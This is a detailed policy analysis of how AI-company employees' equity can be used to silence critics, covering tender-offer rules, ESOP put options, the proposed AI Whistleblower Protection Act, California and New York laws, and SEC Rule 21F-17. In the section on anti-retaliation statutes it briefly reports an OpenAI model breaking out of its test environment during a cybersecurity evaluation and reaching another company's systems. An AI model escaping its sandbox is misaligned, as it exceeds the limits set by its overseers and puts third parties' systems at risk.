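US public companies already face a ban on selective tenders. In 1985, the oil company Unocal offered to buy shares from all its shareholders except Mesa Petroleum, which was trying to take it over. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this as a reasonable defence. That July the SEC proposed to require equal treatment, and it adopted the rules a year later. *Equal treatment of security holders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a tender be open to all holders of the class of securities the buyer wants, and that every seller receive the highest price paid to any seller.

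The SEC reported in the Federal Register (1986) that a substantial majority of commenters had opposed the all-holders rule for companies buying their own shares. Most opponents of the proposals argued that the SEC lacked the authority to make such rules, while supporters wanted protection from discriminatory offers.

Under a companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption from statutory pro rata requirements*, a buyer who is offered more shares than it will buy must accept them "as nearly as may be pro rata", that is, in proportion to what each holder offered. In the example above, former staff would sell their $25 million, and the company could not put current staff first.

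These rules do not cover most private companies, because they apply only to companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or, for purchases of their own stock, that file public reports. In a private tender, the law still forbids fraud and sets a minimum offer period, but the company may choose its sellers. Extending the all-holders rule to large private companies would probably take an act of Congress, because there were doubts about the SEC's authority even in 1986. The rules may be changing, since Cravath's *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026) lists tender offer reforms among its regulatory developments.

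A private company could adopt the same terms by contract, but it would have to adjust them. The SEC's rule protects holders within a class, so a company could exclude former staff by giving them a separate class of stock and making an offer for every other class. The contract would also need to cover vested RSUs, because holders still waiting for their shares do not yet own the securities the buyer wants.

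### Put options in employee ownership plans

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) is a US retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own stock. Many companies with ESOPs are private, so their employees, like OpenAI's, can't sell their shares on a public market. *ESOP Repurchase Obligation Liability*, from NCEO, a nonprofit that studies employee ownership, explains that without a legal remedy employees would probably be stuck with the stock or have to sell it at a discount. Congress therefore gave them a put option, which is the right to sell the stock back to the company.

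Under section 409(h) of the Internal Revenue Code (*Qualifications for tax credit employee stock ownership plans*), an employee who receives shares with no ready market from an employee stock ownership plan can require the employer to buy them "under a fair valuation formula". The employee has at least 60 days after the distribution to do this, and at least another 60 days in the following plan year if they do not sell in the first period. Section 401(a)(28)(C) requires an independent appraiser to value shares that do not trade on a market. The employer therefore cannot refuse to buy from an employee who criticizes it or set its own price.

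It can, however, make the employee wait. An employee who leaves before retirement may have no right to receive the shares until a year after the end of the fifth plan year following the one in which they left. If the plan distributes the whole account at once, the employer can then pay for the shares in instalments over up to five years, with interest and adequate security. Someone who resigned in 2026 might receive the shares at the end of 2032 and the last payment in about 2038. ESOP rules protect a critic's money well, but they would not help a critic who needed cash for a lawyer or a career change.

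The ESOP rules don't apply to ordinary RSUs or stock options, so an AI company would have to offer a similar right to sell shares back to the company (a put) by contract. A put that every holder could use at any time would be expensive. If former staff held 1% of a company worth $852 billion and all of them sold, the company would owe about $8.5 billion, more than OpenAI spent on its 2026 buyback. A put that arises only when the company excludes someone from a tender offer would cost far less. It also wouldn't require an appraisal, because the tender offer would already have set a price.

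### Cost, cash and competitors' employees

An independent administrator would add to the cost of a sale, but probably not by much for a large company. Agents who handle the payments already charge from about $15,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gunderson Dettmer. An administrator with the power to decide who may sell would want more, because holders it turned down might sue. An extra $300,000 would be about 0.004% of a $7 billion sale but 3% of a $10 million sale, so a small start-up might reasonably settle for published rules and an appeal to an arbitrator.

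A fair eligibility list does not make a sale any larger, because it only determines who shares in an amount the board has already set. Companies' need for cash for other things, such as AI companies' heavy spending on computing, is therefore a weak argument against equal access to sales, though it is a good argument against a standing put option.

Retention is a better reason to favour current staff. Carta recommends tenders partly as a reward for long-serving employees, and a company may fear that people will leave sooner if they can sell just as much after leaving. But Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps tech workers sell shares before a listing, told CNBC that employees eventually become ex-employees, and that treating those who leave as opponents can damage morale. A company that still wants to favour its staff could use a fixed formula to give current employees a higher selling limit. That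 would preserve part of the incentive to stay without giving anyone discretion over individuals.

The hardest objection is that a company cannot easily show sensitive information to sellers who work for its competitors. McKinnon advises giving potential participants in a tender financial statements, risk factors and any other information that matters to their decision. OpenAI's objection to sharing such material with competitors' employees was fair, yet it admitted them six months before the SoftBank sale. Goldman noted that three people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared to qualify for that sale. A rule that allows a separate sale for competitors' employees, at the same time and price, would be safer than one that excludes them. An independent adviser could read the sensitive documents for them and recommend only whether to sell, if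 the company's lawyers were satisfied that this met the fraud rules.

Reading tender documents can also make it harder for a critic to speak. A former employee who reads confidential accounts in order to sell shares may later write that the company is overvalued, as Andrew Ho wrote of the leading AI companies, and the company could then accuse that person of using the accounts. Having an adviser read them on the critic's behalf would also help here. Any confidentiality terms should cover only the documents and leave holders free to express opinions based on public information.

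### When the company holds no sale

An administrator can ensure that a critic takes part in a sale, but cannot make the company hold one. OpenAI told employees that it would try to arrange a tender about once a year, depending on its own position and the market. Nearly two years passed between its first and second tenders. Stopping all sales hurts current staff too, but a company may accept that for a year or two.

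A company may also be able to pay favoured employees without a tender offer. Founders sold shares outside the main offer in 27% of the deals that Gunderson Dettmer examined. McKinnon notes that companies can arrange some purchases so that they do not legally count as tender offers. If an administrator controls only tender offers, a company could cancel the next one and let 20 senior employees sell privately to an investor. The administrator's authority should therefore cover every sale of employee equity that the company arranges or approves, perhaps with an exception for very small sales.

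A deadline would solve part of the remaining problem. If the company went 18 months without a sale open to all holders, its transfer restrictions could lapse until it held one, and former staff could look for their own buyers. Companies would resist this, because control over who owns their stock is one of the reasons to stay private. Even with a deadline, former employees of a company that is doing badly may find no one willing to buy their shares.

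## Whistleblower laws and retaliation through equity

A whistleblower statute binds a company without its consent, whereas the company has to agree to any protection in a grant agreement, a charter or a set of tender rules. A court applying the statute looks at why the company canceled a critic's units or left her out of a sale, while a court in a contract case mostly looks at whether the equity documents allowed it. Under the statute, the company breaks the law if it takes either step to punish a protected report, even if the documents leave the decision to its "sole discretion."

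### How an anti-retaliation statute works

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her employer skipped a safety test, and a month later the company cancels her vested units. For her to win under a typical whistleblower statute, the statute must cover her, protect the kind of report she made, list the regulator as a recipient, and forbid the cancellation. Her report must also have contributed to the company's decision. If any of these conditions isn't met, she loses, even if the company behaved badly. If she wins, the statute sets what she receives.

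The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the main federal law on reporting dangers covers only government employees, while the laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had warned the government of that risk might have had no protection, because the risk may not have involved any violation of the law.

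### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced a bill to fill this gap. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version, H.R. 3460. A press release from Senator Chris Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies as a reason for the bill.

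The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Including former employees is essential for protecting equity, because for years after they leave, a company can control whether they sell their shares.

The bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and reports of an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A mistaken report is still protected if the employee's belief was reasonable.

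Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, argues that a whistleblower would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could point to any token measure as its response. The reasonable-belief test reduces this problem, since she need not prove that the response was inadequate. But nobody knows what courts would consider appropriate, and an employee needs to know that before deciding whether to report.

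The report must also go to a listed recipient. External recipients are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress and congressional committees. Internal recipients are the employee's supervisor and anyone at the company she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations.

It protects an employee who tells a senator that a model is dangerous, but it does not cover public criticism, such as publishing the same warning in a newspaper. It would not have protected the Right to Warn letter either.

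Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Federal law already protects some disclosures to the press by government employees, although Gitau and colleagues call letting employees go directly to the public unprecedented in the US. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld that protection for an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. Congress would be extending an existing idea to private companies, though probably against strong opposition.

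### Proving why the company acted

The bill takes its burdens of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The employee must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision, meaning it played some part. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which concerned a securities law with the same burdens, the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

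This is a much better position than a critic has under Delaware's implied covenant of good faith, where she must prove bad faith. Leopold Aschenbrenner attributes his dismissal by OpenAI partly to his memo to the board about weak security. The bill covers security lapses, and board members plausibly have authority to act on them. If his account is accurate, he could probably have shown under the bill that the memo was a contributing factor, and OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him for the alleged leak alone.

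Companies can still win such cases. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it did not fire her because of her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, once she had shown a link between her firing and a protected report, OpenAI would have to support its explanation with strong evidence. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

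An employee who both reports to a regulator and writes an article has a harder case. The company can claim that it punished her only for the article, which the bill does not protect. She can still win if the report contributed to the decision to punish her.

The bill's timetable is badly suited to share sales. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor and can go to court only if it has not issued a final decision within 180 days, but a tender offer may be open for only 10 or 20 business days. The deadline for complaints may also be too short. The bill allows several years for lawsuits, but it takes its complaint procedure from the aviation law, which normally gives workers 90 days to complain. A former employee who learns of a tender four months after it excluded her could be too late. Congress could fix this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

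### Releases and arbitration clauses

Under the bill's anti-waiver clause, no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can waive or alter the rights the bill gives. The release in OpenAI's exit contract would not have barred claims under the bill. An employee could also take a retaliation claim to court despite an arbitration clause like the one in SpaceX's equity plan. A separate claim for breach of the plan might still have to go to arbitration.

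The clause would leave much of OpenAI's exit contract in force. A promise not to disparage the company to journalists does not waive any right under the bill, because the bill gives no right to speak to journalists.

The bill also may not protect employees who disclose confidential information. It protects only a "lawful act", so a company might argue that an employee acted unlawfully by giving trade secrets to an official. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. But that law does not clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, and protecting those reports is the bill's most important addition to existing protections. The bill should state that it protects employees who include confidential information in them.

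### Which actions against equity the bill reaches

The bill never mentions equity. It forbids an employer to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone because of a protected report, or to discriminate against them in any other way in the terms of "employment or post-employment". The ban applies whether the employer acts directly or "indirectly".

Cancelling a former employee's vested units because she went to Congress would very probably violate this. She earned the units by working, and the right to keep them is naturally one of the terms that continue after employment. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but threats are also banned, so threatening to cancel it in response to a protected report could be unlawful even if the company never did so.

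However, OpenAI threatened the equity of every departing employee who declined to sign its exit papers, whether or not they had reported anything. The bill does not protect refusing to sign a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, so on the public facts he would probably have had no claim over the loss of his units even if the bill had been law in 2024.

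A forced buyback can also be discrimination if the company redeems a whistleblower's units and leaves other people's alone. Paying a fair price does not excuse it, though it limits the damages to any growth in the units' value that she missed. Refusing a whistleblower's transfer can likewise be discrimination if the board routinely approves other people's.

Exclusion from a tender offer is less clearly covered. A company would argue that it had no duty to hold a sale, so a place in one is not a term of employment or post-employment. That argument is strong in contract law but weaker under a discrimination statute. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), which concerned a law firm's refusal to make a woman partner, the Supreme Court held that an employer may not provide a job benefit in a discriminatory way, even if it was free not to offer the benefit. The statute in that case covered the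 "privileges" of employment as well as its terms and conditions. The AI bill omits "privileges", and adding it would strengthen the argument that the bill covers tender offers.

The company that runs the tender must also count as an employer. The bill's definition includes companies and partnerships that pay any compensation for a person's work, which might cover an entity like Aestas that held OpenAI staff's units. An outside investor who declines to buy a critic's equity is not her employer. If the company privately asked the investor to refuse, the word "indirectly" should cover the request, but the critic would have to find out about it.

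If a company holds no tender offer, the bill gives a whistleblower almost no protection, because everyone is in the same position and she has not suffered discrimination. A new eligibility rule that happens to exclude her is an intermediate case. The rule's timing could help her show that her report contributed to it, but the company would argue that the rule applies to everyone.

### What a lost year is worth

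A whistleblower who wins under the bill gets her job back, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The Labor Department or the court may also order "any other appropriate remedy". The total value depends heavily on whether back pay includes equity.

Take an employee whose company dismisses her for a protected report. She loses one year's salary of $300,000 and $400,000 of equity that would have vested that year, so her loss is $700,000. If back pay means salary alone, the award is

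2 × $300,000 = $600,000

If it includes equity, the award is

2 × ($300,000 + $400,000) = $1,400,000

In the first case she gets less than she lost, even though the bill doubles her back pay. The court could also take a middle course, doubling the salary and awarding the equity once as compensatory damages.

| Treatment of the equity | Award before interest and legal costs |
|---|---|
| The court leaves it out | $600,000 |
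| The court awards it once | $1,000,000 |
| The court doubles it as back pay | $1,400,000 |

Gitau and colleagues think the bill as written probably lets people recover lost vested equity and may let them recover unvested equity, but they find the case law thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, the California ruling that stock options are not wages. That ruling would not settle what "back pay" means in a federal statute, but a company could use it to argue for the smallest award. An employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on the question.

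### Valuing private shares

A court that agrees to compensate an employee for lost equity must still decide what it was worth. Shares in a public company have a daily market price. A private company may have one share price from its last funding round, another from its last tender offer, and a lower valuation that it obtained for tax purposes. Investors in a funding round often buy preferred stock, which has rights that employees' common stock lacks, so its price can overstate what the employee lost. The company may also ask for a discount because she could not have sold her shares freely.

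The date used to value the shares can matter even more. Suppose the $400,000 in the example was 4,000 shares at $100 each. By the time of trial three years later, the price might be $250 or $25. If the court counts equity as back pay and uses the price at trial, the total award is $2.6 million at $250 a share and $800,000 at $25. If it uses the price on the vesting date, the award is $1.4 million either way. If the price has risen, the employee will argue that she would have held the shares until trial, and if it has fallen, the company will argue that she would have.

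A court could avoid much of this dispute by ordering the company to deliver the shares. The bill's phrase "any other appropriate remedy" seems broad enough to allow such an order. Delivery would not help her much if the company could then exclude her from every sale, so the order should also give her the same access to sales as other holders.

### Two proposals to name equity

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed that the back-pay remedy should expressly include "equity or equity-like compensation". They cite self-reported data in which Anthropic engineers had median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. They also argue that a $600,000 award would be too small to matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Their change would resolve the main uncertainty in the example above, but not the valuation problem. To compensate for future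 losses, they suggest early vesting, which would help people who can't realistically return to their old jobs.

In August, Sayidali and colleagues called for one sentence that would expressly make equity clawbacks a form of unlawful retaliation. A statute needs both this prohibition and the July proposal's change to what a successful whistleblower receives. If the statute named equity only in the back-pay remedy, a company could argue that its treatment of a former employee's vested units was not retaliation in the first place.

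"Clawback" is too narrow, though. It plainly covers taking units away, but perhaps not letting the holder keep them while barring her from selling. Better wording would forbid a company to cancel, buy back or withhold equity, or to restrict its sale, because of a protected report.

The back-pay remedy also works poorly for someone excluded from a sale. Suppose a former employee holds 5,000 shares and is excluded from a tender offer at $400 a share, which would have paid her $2 million. She loses $500,000 if she sells two years later at $300, but gains $1 million if she sells at $600, even though she may have gone those two years without money for a house or a lawyer. Neither result involves lost wages, so doubling back pay does nothing for her. A court would do better to order the company to buy her shares at the tender price if she still wants to sell.

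Fines could deter companies from excluding people from tender offers, even when the exclusion causes little measurable loss. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want criminal penalties for individuals who deliberately retaliate. Large fines on companies seem more useful than prosecutions, because several people may be involved in a decision to exclude someone, making it hard to attribute to any one of them.

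### Employers' objections

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that companies using or developing AI could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards seen as insufficient, "or other subjective concerns". It also noted that the bill might cover every employer that uses AI tools. The bill's definition of "employer" supports that reading, since it includes anyone in commerce who pays for work. Industry groups might therefore push to limit the bill to AI developers.

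Supporters could accept a narrower bill without losing much, because it would still cover the people whose equity is most at risk. The complaint about subjectivity is less persuasive. An employee's belief must be reasonable, and Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for three decades in cases about government employees.

Employers have a better argument against doubling equity. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could send a report to a regulator first and then claim $1.4 million. The company would have to overcome a 90-day presumption of retaliation. An honest company would defend itself by keeping records and treating people consistently, as Fisher Phillips advises. But clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, and many companies would settle weak claims rather than risk the award.

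One compromise is to double the salary but award the equity only once, for a total of $1 million in the example. That would fully compensate the employee and add $300,000. The company would pay less than under the July proposal, but a separate fine could deter retaliation without giving employees a reason to bring weak claims.

### Evidence on money and protection

There is little evidence on how strongly money affects whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 facts about each case, including the whistleblower's motives and what happened afterwards.

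At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, and 27% had financial ones. Only four people used a formal process that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker don't conclude that money is unimportant. They recommend rewards above the 10% to 30% of penalties that US financial regulators offer, unless the penalties are very large.

Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. At least 43% had feared retaliation before they reported, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

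This evidence supports legal protection in general, but it can't show how many people stay silent because of their equity. Everyone in the sample spoke up, so it excludes people whom money deterred, and those who reported despite their fears may have cared unusually little about money. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and consists of famous cases. It also ends before the AI industry's equity disputes began.

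A reward could help where damages are hard to prove, but it would depend on the government collecting a penalty. Replacing $2 million of equity with a 30% reward would require a penalty of about $6.7 million. A warning about a danger that breaks no law might not lead to a penalty. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, so for now its protection of equity matters more.

### California and New York

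California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has a whistleblower section. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced AI models, passed the legislature that year without one. New York protects private-sector whistleblowers mainly through section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to all industries.

| | Federal bill | SB 53 | New York section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and individual contractors |
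| Dangers they can report | Substantial and specific dangers to which the company has not responded appropriately | Specific and substantial dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Main outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Public bodies |
| Remedies the text names | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Injunctions and legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |

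SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many serious dangers fall below that threshold. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, for example by breaking the safety rules the developer published. But it covers only some employees and does not mention former ones, so someone who reports a danger after leaving may have no claim if the company then cancels her equity.

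On contracts, SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill. It bars developers from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report or retaliates against her for making one. An equity plan that cancelled units because of such a report would violate this ban. A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, which might secure her place in a tender offer before it closes. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add injunctions to the federal bill, though mainly to help whistleblowers keep their jobs during a case.

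New York's law fits equity better in some respects. It lets employees recover lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", and a court could more easily include RSUs in that phrase than in "back pay". It also expressly forbids penalising former employees. An employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. The main limitation for AI staff is that many of them work in California and probably can't use New York law. Neither state's law protects an employee who simply publishes an essay.

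### The bills in Congress

Neither version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, lists both as pending. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons sought faster passage by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither chamber is known to have adopted the whistleblower amendment.

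The Great American AI Act, a draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, also has a whistleblower section. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, it offers double back pay but protects only reports of violations of federal AI law. An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law would apparently have no protection.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. That could include SB 53's whistleblower section, while New York's section 740 should survive because it applies to all industries. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. But for a safety researcher in California, it could replace protection for reporting a catastrophic danger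 with protection only for reporting legal violations. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblowers and their supporters had already urged Congress not to trade state AI laws for federal protections, MacKenzie reports in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*.

The draft had opponents for other reasons too. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expected the draft to fail. In July, its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, focused on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no whistleblower section. The new bill would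 still override parts of state AI safety laws, but only on those three subjects, so SB 53's protections for employees would have a better chance of surviving. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

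## Laws against making pay conditional on silence

An anti-retaliation statute, such as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, helps an employee only after she has made a report and the company has punished her for it. OpenAI's exit papers restricted employees before they had reported anything. Nearly everyone apparently signed them, and a retaliation law would have given those who signed and kept quiet no grounds to sue. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the current AI bills on this point, arguing that the bills do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak.

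Another kind of law makes it illegal for a company to offer a restrictive contract, even if the employee never signs it, never speaks and never loses any money. A regulator can prove the violation from the document, without investigating why the company treated a particular employee as it did.

### Why unenforceable agreements still deter people

If a legislature makes contracts that tie pay to silence unenforceable but still lets employers offer them, employees may obey them anyway. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, draws on interviews with officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that help people report wrongdoing or advise employers. Most of the specialists thought that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs discourage reporting. They explained that courts will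 probably refuse to enforce the broadest NDAs, but the employees who signed them may not know that. Two specialists added that the cost of asking a lawyer can be enough to stop someone.

GAO chose the organisations by its own judgement and did not survey employees, so its study can't be used to estimate how many reports NDAs prevent. But the explanation fits what happened at OpenAI, where some people had seven days to work out what they were signing, with much of their wealth at stake.

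Of the four agencies GAO examined, only the SEC takes direct action against restrictive agreements. The Federal Trade Commission has published statements calling such clauses unenforceable, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration refuses to approve settlements that contain them.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011, after Congress told it to pay awards to whistleblowers in large cases. The current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding unless the agreement protects certain information about a client's legal representation.

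The SEC reads "impede" to include putting an obstacle in someone's way, whether or not it stops them. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements to get severance pay. The agreements let them talk to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC found a violation (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026), although it acknowledged that it knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the clause and of no attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement.

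Awards can be large enough to matter to someone who risks losing equity. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of at least $1.25 million. OpenAI's exit contract contained a waiver much like Foot Locker's.

The SEC's case against the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw is closer to the dispute over vested equity. From 2011 to 2023, the firm required about 400 departing employees to sign releases before it would pay them deferred compensation and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Each employee had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government body (SEC, *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P*, 2023). Someone who had already complained could either lie or refuse to sign and lose the money. Some exit agreements also required people who didn't sign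 to return deferred pay they had already received and to cover the firm's costs of recovering it. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the firm's terms had at first discouraged from contacting the agency.

D. E. Shaw paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. That is about $25,000 per release, although the penalty also covered the confidentiality terms in its employment contracts. The firm had emailed all staff in 2017 that no agreement stopped them from talking to regulators, but it did not change the releases, and the email did not prevent the penalty. Two Sigma, another investment firm, put a similar assurance in the agreements themselves. National Law Review reports that the SEC still found a violation because departing employees had to state that they had filed no complaint.

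Even so, the SEC did not object to D. E. Shaw tying deferred pay to a signed release. The firm rewrote the release and kept requiring some departing staff to sign it before they received that pay. By the same logic, a company could withhold earned pay until an employee promised not to criticise it in the press, as long as the contract left her free to deal with the SEC.

The rule covers companies that aren't listed on a stock market. The SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, had agreed in September 2023 to pay $225,000 for making some departing employees waive whistleblower awards. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2023) noted that the agency had not often charged a private company under the rule.

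No court has ruled on any of this. Every case has ended in a settlement, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes. A company willing to litigate could argue that a clause didn't impede anyone if it never stopped anyone from reporting. The lawyer Keith Bishop also asks whether the SEC's authority is as wide as the rule's wording in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*

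### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, about a formal complaint they had recently filed, and asked the agency to enforce its rules against OpenAI's agreements swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also alleged that OpenAI made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, called the contracts illegal. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman that he feared the agreements were stifling protected disclosures to regulators.

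The allegation about awards looks the strongest, because the exit contract contained a waiver of awards and the SEC has penalised others for the same thing. OpenAI's change of policy in May 2024 would not have protected it, since Foot Locker paid a penalty even though it had removed its own clause before the SEC contacted it. No SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint had become public by early December 2026, but the agency generally keeps its investigations confidential, so this does not mean it rejected the complaint.

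### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought 11 cases over efforts to impede whistleblowers in the year to September 2024, more than in any earlier year. It brought seven on a single day, which cost the companies over $3 million in total, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Brings Additional Enforcement Actions Based on Employment Agreements* (2023, later updated). GAO counted 32 such cases between 2011 and November 2024, with penalties of up to $18 million.

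Two Sigma settled in January 2025, in Gensler's last days as chair. The Foot Locker case came 16 months later and was the first under his successor, Paul Atkins. Troutman Pepper Locke reads it as a sign that the rule remains a priority, but one small settlement in more than a year is weak evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists whistleblower-rule cases among those "notably absent", though Two Sigma settled during that fiscal year.

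SEC enforcement of all kinds has fallen. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026), in *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, counted 67 SEC actions between October 2025 and March 2026, against 201 a year earlier. The drop may be easing. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which also counts follow-on cases, found 122 actions in the first half of 2026, against 146 a year earlier, and the pace rose over those six months. When employees rely on one agency to enforce a ban, their protection depends on who runs that agency.

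### Speech that the SEC rule leaves out

Even if the SEC enforced the rule vigorously, most criticism of AI companies would remain unprotected, because the rule covers only communication with SEC staff about securities violations. An engineer can use it if she thinks her company has misled investors about a model's safety, but not if she thinks the model is dangerous and the company has told investors the truth. It also doesn't protect talking to a newspaper.

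It also does little for the people who signed. The penalties go to the US Treasury. GAO reports that the SEC can fine a company and ask a court to order it to change its behavior, but can't reverse a dismissal.

### State and federal limits on buying silence

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code bars employers from requiring an employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement that stops her from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether as a condition of her job or in exchange for a raise or bonus. It also bars exit agreements that prohibit such disclosures. The section protects disclosure of anything she reasonably believes to be illegal, and companies must include a sentence from the statute in their contracts to inform her of this right.

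The California law still lets companies require secrecy about trade secrets and the amount of a severance payment. It also exempts negotiated settlements of discrimination and harassment claims the employee has already filed. Companies must give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have satisfied. The main limitation for AI staff is that the law protects only speech about "unlawful" acts, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

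Section 5-336 of New York's General Obligations Law covers settlements of discrimination, harassment and retaliation claims. An employer can keep the facts secret only if the person who complained prefers it, and she has up to 21 days to consider. Since November 2023, her release of the claim is unenforceable if the settlement makes her forfeit any of the money for breaking a promise of silence. An employer that includes a clawback can therefore lose the release it paid for, even if no regulator gets involved. OpenAI's exit contract had a similar term, which let the company recover equity from people who disparaged it, but section 5-336 doesn't reach that contract because it covers only settlements of these claims.

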